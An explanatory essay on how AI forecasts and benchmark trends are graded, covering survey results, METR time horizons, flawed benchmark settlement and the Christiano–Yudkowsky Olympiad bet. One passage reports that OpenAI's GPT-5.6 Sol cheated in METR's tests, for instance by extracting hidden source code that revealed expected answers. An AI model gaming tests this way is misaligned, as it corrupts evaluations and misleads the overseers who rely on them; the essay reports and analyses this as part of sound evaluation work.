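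One explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. Someone with Erdil's view could forecast 90% on every test and still expect most jobs to be safe for decades, because real work is messier. RE-Bench's problems, for example, give quick and clear feedback, while researchers at AI companies work on several things at once in millions of lines of code.

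This can't be the whole explanation, because people with short timelines did tend to forecast higher scores. Forecasting higher made them more accurate where progress beat the median forecast, as on Cybench, and less accurate where it fell short, as on SWE-bench Verified. With only five benchmarks, these effects roughly cancelled out.

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, notes that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for HLMI was 2030. It says this would "naively indicate" that HLMI is on track for 2030. The inference is weak, because people who expected HLMI later were about as accurate. The year's scores would have been good evidence about timelines only if the two groups had made clearly different forecasts and one had been right.

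### How a numerical question can settle badly

Several of these questions were hard to settle, even though they asked for a number. Epoch AI first reported the best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It also moved the best AI system from below the human benchmark of 72.4%, set by computer science students, to about level with it.

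OSWorld's maintainers also revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can change. So the 24.5% at the start of the year and the 72.6% at the end are scores on somewhat different tests.

The RE-Bench question asked for the best score on the original seven tasks, but the result that settled it, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. In that case, the forecast of 1.1 was less accurate than it looks.

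The survey told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45% in a US AI Safety Institute test that Binksmith and colleagues didn't know about at the time. The final score has a smaller flaw, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic had reproduced only 39 of the 40 tasks, and Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those.

The questions on OpenAI's risk ratings had a worse problem, because OpenAI could change the scale. It rated its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the scheme and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could settle the question about persuasion. The ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy had already risen, which the median forecasts had put at 60% and 65% likely.

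That left the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to call this question ambiguous, because the new scheme covered such risks differently. The organisers eventually resolved it as yes, although the median forecast had been 30%. That decision determined whether the median forecaster appeared to have any skill on the risk ratings. The median's Brier score is 0.14 without this question and 0.26 with it, while always saying 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better).

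Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. He had also made forecasts, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. This prevented him from publicly benefiting from a favourable decision, but it didn't make the decisions independent.

The most serious fault, found after the survey had ended, was in SWE-bench Verified. Respondents had overestimated progress on this benchmark, as had *AI 2027*. It forecast 85% for mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because earlier checks had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding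 benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every problem correctly but had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%. OpenAI also found that solutions had leaked into some models' training data, which would push scores up. A score of 80.9% is hard to interpret because one fault lowers it and the other raises it.

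Code can also pass the tests without being usable. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. This doesn't affect who was right, because the forecast was about the score, but it supports people like Erdil, who doubt that we can learn much about real work from the score.

### Earlier forecasts, from 2019 to 2023

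Earlier forecasts of benchmark scores had mostly been too low. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they greatly underestimated progress, that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that experts underestimated progress even more. In the 2022 tournament, however, the experts were closer than the superforecasters on both benchmarks, so neither group has been consistently better.

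*The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. Its examples are closely related, as the AI questions in the 2022 tournament were, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent examples would be. The 2025 survey's result on SWE-bench Verified is also evidence against the conclusion.

Forecasts on a larger set of questions had more mixed results. In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023.

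Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values, and Prieto checked where the outcome fell in it. If forecasters are unbiased, outcomes should fall above the median about as often as below it. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions combined. Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could have been chance.

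This fits a popular view that AI has had surprisingly little effect on the world given how surprisingly well it does on tests. Prieto was cautious about it. The computing questions were partly about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT had been out for long.

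Part of the pattern reversed in the 2025 survey, where respondents were roughly right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue. The contrast was sharper for Cotra, who placed third. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, but predicted only $17bn in revenue.

Prieto also compared the forecasts with chance, defined as spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The Metaculus forecasts beat chance on about 70% of questions. Their average log score was 0.70, where chance scores 0, but the average for similar questions across the site was 2.17. Either these questions were unusually hard or people forecast them less carefully, despite the prize money. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and accuracy didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100.

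### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round from late 2025 that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

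This apparent five-year error comes from a test with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. The best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one, though between them they had solved three different problems. The problems also change over time, and the forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so an easy set or a lucky run can raise the final answer, but a hard set can't lower it. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that they misunderstand AI progress in general.

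A survey round in April and May 2026 asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the experts' and superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left.

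The experts expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace since 2019. But they seem to have expected a slowdown afterwards. If it kept doubling every seven months, the time horizon would pass 8 hours in the second half of 2027, while the median expert gave 2030 and the median superforecaster gave 2028.

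Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the same trend and still forecast too low. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she revised her forecast, writing that the year-end figure will probably exceed 100 hours.

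A forecast of very fast progress on a benchmark can be hard to check if it is right, because the best systems will be close to the maximum score. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release. METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, for example, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

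Cotra also made ten forecasts about practical tasks rather than benchmark scores. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance of being possible for AI by the end of 2026, and five harder tasks about a 20% chance. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she counted three of the easier tasks as done or probably done by 13 August, including playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old. She thought AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

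These forecasts were harder to settle than forecasts of benchmark scores. Cotra couldn't tell whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, because every part of the job seemed feasible but she knew of no case where an agent had done it all. She had also given AI a 20% chance of writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI systems had since proved new results, but several people doubted that the systems could explain those results well enough to write the paper. Cotra called the forecast ambiguous, though she felt it had been "beaten in spirit".

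AI Digest and AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026, and it closed on 25 January. Its questions settle at the end of the year, so there is no final grading yet. One asks how fast METR's time horizons are doubling, and this time the organisers planned for the test to change. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a prediction market on the same question, they will use a new set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as difficult as old ones of the same length. The organisers may have to judge whether the difficulty is comparable after they have seen the scores.

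## Whether a new AI result is ahead of trend

A trendline is a forecast, so anyone can grade it by comparing its prediction with the result. When a new AI model gets a high score, its admirers often claim that it is ahead of the trend and sceptics reply that it is on trend, but both treat the trendline as a fixed standard. METR's time horizons are a good test case for grading a trendline, because people on all sides cite them and METR publishes the numbers behind them.

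### From task lengths to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, range from picking the right file out of four, which takes a person 3 seconds, to projects that take 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

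For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. In practice, 80% horizons are a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour might succeed at 12-minute tasks 80% of the time and at five-hour tasks 20% of the time.

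METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for an hour.

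The doubling time comes from a second fit. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew the best straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The line then gives forecasts:

horizon after d days = starting horizon × 2^(d ÷ doubling time)

### Grading the trend on Claude Opus 4.5

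In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of estimates based on more tasks. METR estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and a doubling time of only 89 days among models released since 2024.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from Sonnet's 60 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days gives about 150 minutes for Opus 4.5, and the faster rate (88.6 days before rounding) gives about 508. METR measured 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Only the faster forecast falls within that interval, so the faster trend seems to fit better.

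But only the slower rate, a doubling time of seven months, was a real forecast, because METR published it in March 2025, eight months before Opus 4.5 existed. METR fitted the 89-day rate afterwards to a set of models that included Opus 4.5, so that line was bound to pass fairly close to Opus 4.5's result.

Kwa and colleagues had suspected a faster trend. They noticed that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and they got a doubling time of 143 days using only 2024 models, which implies a time horizon of 225 minutes for Opus 4.5. According to a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report had mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months, based on six data points. That implies a time horizon of about 210 to 480 minutes, which includes the actual result. Anyone who took this suggestion seriously in early 2025 deserves some credit, but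 METR itself had little confidence in it.

Whether Opus 4.5 was clearly ahead of the slower forecast also depends on which tasks METR used. On the old tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes and Opus 4.5 had 289, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. At the slower rate, Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of 140 minutes, which is inside that interval. So it was clearly ahead of the forecast on the new tasks, but not clearly ahead on the old ones.

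In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the whole interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks fell by 20%, its lower end would be 136 minutes, and the interval would then include the slower forecast of 150 minutes.

### Where the line starts

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only one possible starting point. The table shows the prediction for Opus 4.5 at each rate, starting from three different models and using METR's January estimates.

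| Starting model | Its horizon | Days until Opus 4.5 | 207-day doubling | 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 min | 273 | 150 min | 508 min |
| o3 | 121 min | 222 | 254 min | 687 min |
| GPT-5 | 214 min | 109 | 308 min | 502 min |

Starting from GPT-5, the slower rate predicts 308 minutes for Opus 4.5, close to the 320 that METR measured. Someone who started there could say that Opus 4.5 was on the seven-month trend, while someone who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use the same data to say that its result was more than twice what the trend predicted. If the starting model was itself above the trend line, later models look less impressive. A line through all the leading models is less sensitive to the choice of starting model, but the analyst still has to choose the first year. In METR's January estimates, the doubling time is 196 days starting from 2019,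 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, released a week after METR published the 89-day rate, was the first good test of that rate. Projecting forward from Opus 4.5 gave 9.4 hours at the 89-day rate and 6.8 hours at the slower one. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, closer to the faster forecast, but the interval around it easily included both.

Intervals this wide make it easy for a model to count as on trend. In November 2025, METR called OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trend, with a horizon of 162 minutes and an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 56 minutes, that interval fits any doubling time from about 100 days to 21 months. This range overstates the uncertainty about growth, because the errors in different models' horizons are closely related. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long,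 but the trend's slope would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon.

### When the tasks change

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because estimates for older models went down (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and estimates for recent models went up (by 55% for GPT-5). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

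Costa (2026) tries to convert one version into the other in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint. Costa fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of the seven models measured on both versions. The slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), which means that one doubling on the old tasks counts as about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. If the new tasks multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the slope would be 1 and the doubling time would be unchanged.

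Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, almost exactly METR's new figure of 89. The two calculations should agree, since they use much of the same data. But the comparison shows that the shorter doubling time is no evidence that AI progress sped up in the meantime.

Seven models are too few to estimate the conversion precisely. Costa calculates that a study this size would reliably detect a slope different from 1 only if the difference were about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models. The method also treats the old horizons as exact, though they are very uncertain. Costa recommends testing a planned set of models, from weak to strong, on both versions whenever a benchmark changes.

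The conversion can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.3 using plain percentages, 2.0 using their logarithms, and 0.98 using log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). An analyst could therefore use the same twelve scores to report that MMLU-Pro spreads models out much more than MMLU does, or about as much.

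Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose with task length overall, but hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted success on held-out tasks better than the usual method did, according to several proper scoring rules.

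This doesn't necessarily undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's chart may be a good index of ability even where its task lengths in minutes are wrong. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than METR's.

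Switching to another benchmark can change the measured trend more than revising one. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, about half the 143 days they got from 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low for its easiest problems, which would make weak models look weaker and progress look faster.

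### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, people disagreed about whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about language models, pointed out that it was near trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it above trend on cybersecurity tasks.

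A model can be far ahead of trend in one field and still close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), because Epoch AI builds the index from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, using the kind of statistics that puts students who sat different exams on one scale. For example, if an index were a plain average of 20 tests, a model a year ahead of trend on one test and on trend on the other 19 would be less than three weeks ahead on the index.

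But looking at many separate tests makes it easy to find an exception. With 20 unrelated tests, each with a 95% prediction interval, at least one result has a 40% chance of being above its interval even if nothing unusual has happened. The cybersecurity result still matters, because hacking ability is important whatever happens elsewhere. People who defend computer networks should care more about that result than about the ECI, but it is weaker evidence than the ECI that AI in general has sped up.

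A result above trend can be a one-off jump or part of a faster trend. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, later models should follow a higher line that rises at the old rate, whereas if progress had sped up, they should move further and further above the old line. A single model can't show which has happened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, grants that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks unreleased models rule this out.

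### When models outgrow the test

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail often. It was running out of them by early 2026, when its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded set as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

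This ceiling makes it hard to test for acceleration. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's rule and leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend fit. The rule excludes bad measurements, but also the models most likely to be ahead of trend.

Cheating can make the measurement very unreliable, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) tested the model in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three very different horizons, depending on how it counted the cheating.

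| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Starting from Opus 4.5, the slower trend predicts a time horizon of about 11 hours on the date of METR's report, and the faster one predicts about 28. Depending on how cheating is counted, GPT-5.6 Sol was on the slower trend, far ahead of both trends, or beyond the chart's range. Counting every case of cheating as a failure can make the horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success rewards a model for finding flaws in the test. Leaving those attempts out meant that METR had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

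METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but the conclusion can't serve as evidence that the trend continued, because METR assumed the trend to reach it.

### Evidence from November 2026

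The best evidence that progress has beaten its old trend comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on company data that outsiders can't normally see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was an index of benchmarks that Anthropic itself uses. Since the interval is well above 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the speedup.

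METR thought the index might exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also thought progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal rate look like acceleration. Readers can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Those models may well give a truer picture of the company's abilities. But adding them to the end of a baseline that contains only released models makes progress look faster than it was, because a company may have had the released models for months before their release dates.

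OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the ECI, measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. Because the two periods overlap, this comparison would understate any recent acceleration.

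METR also began to replace tasks that had become too easy for AI models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was published as an update on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse where success takes judgment. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but it was about seven. Readers who use the four-month figure as their baseline will underestimate how much has changed.

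Even a steady trend on benchmarks may not hold for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks inside the company than METR's chart implies, and that the length of those tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart's trend. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

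A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of only a few hours, while METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours. This is good evidence that horizons measured on tidy test problems overstate what AI can do in a real laboratory. It is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because OpenAI's staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones but improved at a similar rate on both.

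### Fixing the interval in advance

The fairest way to judge a new score is to compare it with a prediction interval fixed before the score came out. A prediction interval is the range in which the next result should fall, say 80% of the time, if the trend continues. It is wider than the confidence interval for the trend itself because individual models scatter around the line. For example, extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with METR's interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time gives a range of only 132 to 188 minutes for Opus 4.5. That range reflects uncertainty about the slope but not the scatter of individual models.

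For a straight line through n earlier models, the usual prediction interval is

predicted value ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² ÷ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here, s is the typical scatter around the line, x is the new model's release date, the xᵢ are the earlier models' release dates, and x̄ is their average. The multiplier k depends on n and on the chosen level, such as 80%. The last term under the root widens the interval as the forecast moves further from the existing data.

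As a rough example, we can fit a line to the logarithms of METR's revised January 2026 horizon estimates for the two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5. On this line, the horizon doubles every 138 days and would be about 300 minutes for Opus 4.5, very close to the actual 320. The models scatter around the line by about three-quarters of a doubling, and the 80% prediction interval runs from about 100 to 900 minutes. By this test, Opus 4.5 was on trend and would have needed a horizon of about 15 hours to be clearly ahead of it. With more models, the interval would probably be narrower. The line also has the benefit of hindsight, because it uses the revised estimates.

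For a fair test, the forecaster should also say beforehand which version of the tasks counts, where the trend line starts, whether unreleased models count, and what happens if a model cheats or reaches the highest level the tasks can measure. About one in ten results will land above an 80% interval by chance, so one such result doesn't prove acceleration. Several in a row would be much stronger evidence.

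People who think progress has sped up can also publish a steeper line and compare the two by log score. If METR had published both the 207-day and the 89-day forecasts before Opus 4.5, each with a scatter of three-quarters of a doubling, the result of 320 minutes would have favored the faster forecast by about 1 bit, or odds of about 2 to 1.

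## The bet on gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Log scores can compare two forecasters even without a trendline. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed to such a comparison in early 2022. They had spent much of late 2021 discussing how AI would progress and struggled to find a near-term question on which they clearly disagreed.

### Why the broad views were hard to test

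Christiano expects AI progress to be fairly continuous. He argues that when many people work on something valuable, they usually improve it step by step, so AI should have large economic effects for some years before it transforms the world. Yudkowsky thinks someone may find a method that quickly makes AI far more capable, with little warning in the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his reply to people who point to smooth trends, which is that progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know what to plot.

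In one transcribed discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. He doubted that anyone could have predicted it from the history of travel. Ajeya Cotra replied on Christiano's behalf that the first aeroplane barely affected travel, and that aircraft became important only after decades of investment. Christiano would expect smooth progress in the cost per mile, which many people were trying to reduce, but not in the height a machine could reach. Both accounts fit the history of flight. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about where AI was in that history, because Christiano thought AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened.

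Yudkowsky expected that he and Christiano would be unable to arrange a bet on any trend because both would want the same side. He imagined Christiano offering to bet that some trend would continue, and himself answering "No that is MY trend". Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything, but Yudkowsky had few confident forecasts because he thinks most of the future is hard to predict.

Christiano also allowed for jumps in fields where few people work. In 2021 a new system learned to play Atari games from perhaps a quarter of the data an earlier one needed. Yudkowsky thought this might falsify Christiano's view. Christiano found it only mildly surprising, since few people had been trying to improve that measure.

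Other disagreements would have taken too long to settle. Christiano thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within some four-year period before AI ended or transformed the world. But Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

### Two probabilities for one contest

In November 2021 they found that they disagreed about AI in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school pupils with six problems, each worth seven points. The IMO Grand Challenge was a proposal to build an AI that could win a gold medal. Forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%.

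Christiano first put the probability of gold below 4%. He then looked through ten years of Olympiad problems and decided that an impressive theorem prover might conceivably have won gold in six of those years. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and an AI would have several contests to get lucky in. He raised his probability of gold to 8%, but gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

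Christiano (2022) published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI had to win gold under the contest's time limits at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and it had to be built before that Olympiad. Christiano also gave a probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 but sometimes problem 3, depending on the subjects. Yudkowsky never gave a competing probability for this. A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky no credit, because Christiano considered those much more likely. The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, and he took Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

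### What one bit is worth

The table gives each man's log score for gold, and shows what the result would do to someone who had trusted them equally.

| Result | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Difference | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | −3.64 bits | −2.64 bits | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 67 to 33 for Yudkowsky |
| No gold | −0.12 bits | −0.25 bits | 0.13 bits to Christiano | 52 to 48 for Christiano |

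Yudkowsky gains one bit from a gold because he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. Without a gold, Christiano's probability would have been higher, but only by a ratio of 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, so he would have needed almost eight such results to gain one bit.

The lopsided payoff was fair because both men thought gold unlikely. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits. Neither could expect to learn much from one contest, and gaining one bit on average would take about twenty independent bets like it. Christiano wrote that a larger portfolio would be better. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage later used a list of tasks for their own bet.

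Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after a gold. A reader objected that this was far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He suggested that the bet was between two people who had each thought for a few hours, so its outcome is weak evidence about whose model of AI is right.

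Yudkowsky could also win the bet without having made a good forecast. If an AI won gold, he would score 1.64 bits worse than someone who had said 50%. One reader of Christiano's post said 30%, which would beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits. However, such forecasts are easy to pick out afterwards, and others were much lower, including the 2.3% from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

### The result and how it settled

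In July 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard, solving four of the six problems. Under Christiano's terms this earned Yudkowsky nothing.

OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. According to the announcement, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Two days later Google reported the same score on the same five problems, according to Willison (2025) in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both systems failed to solve problem 6, the hardest by Christiano's rule.

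Christiano conceded. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either he or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A comment below Christiano's post reports that the market resolved yes "with Paul confirming".

Yudkowsky had forecast that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, but Christiano's wording required an AI built before the contest. Some traders argued that a new model winning gold on the 2024 problems should count if it had never seen them. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano told them that he would judge only by that year's Olympiad and expected Yudkowsky to agree. He also wrote in the market's rules that he expected companies to grade their own systems and that he would accept a grading that looked defensible.

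An open-source requirement could have reversed the result. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, but Yudkowsky had excluded this from his forecast as an irrelevant obstacle. Another market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, required only that some people outside the company have access to the AI, and it resolved no. Had the bet included the open-source rule, Christiano would have gained 0.13 bits, even though the AI's performance at the Olympiad would have been the same.

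### Why Epoch AI learned little from the gold

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was poor evidence of new capabilities because five of the six problems were unusually easy and the other was extremely hard. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems on a difficulty scale where 25 is medium and 50 is "brutal". He rated the five that the systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Since 2000, only one other Olympiad has had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

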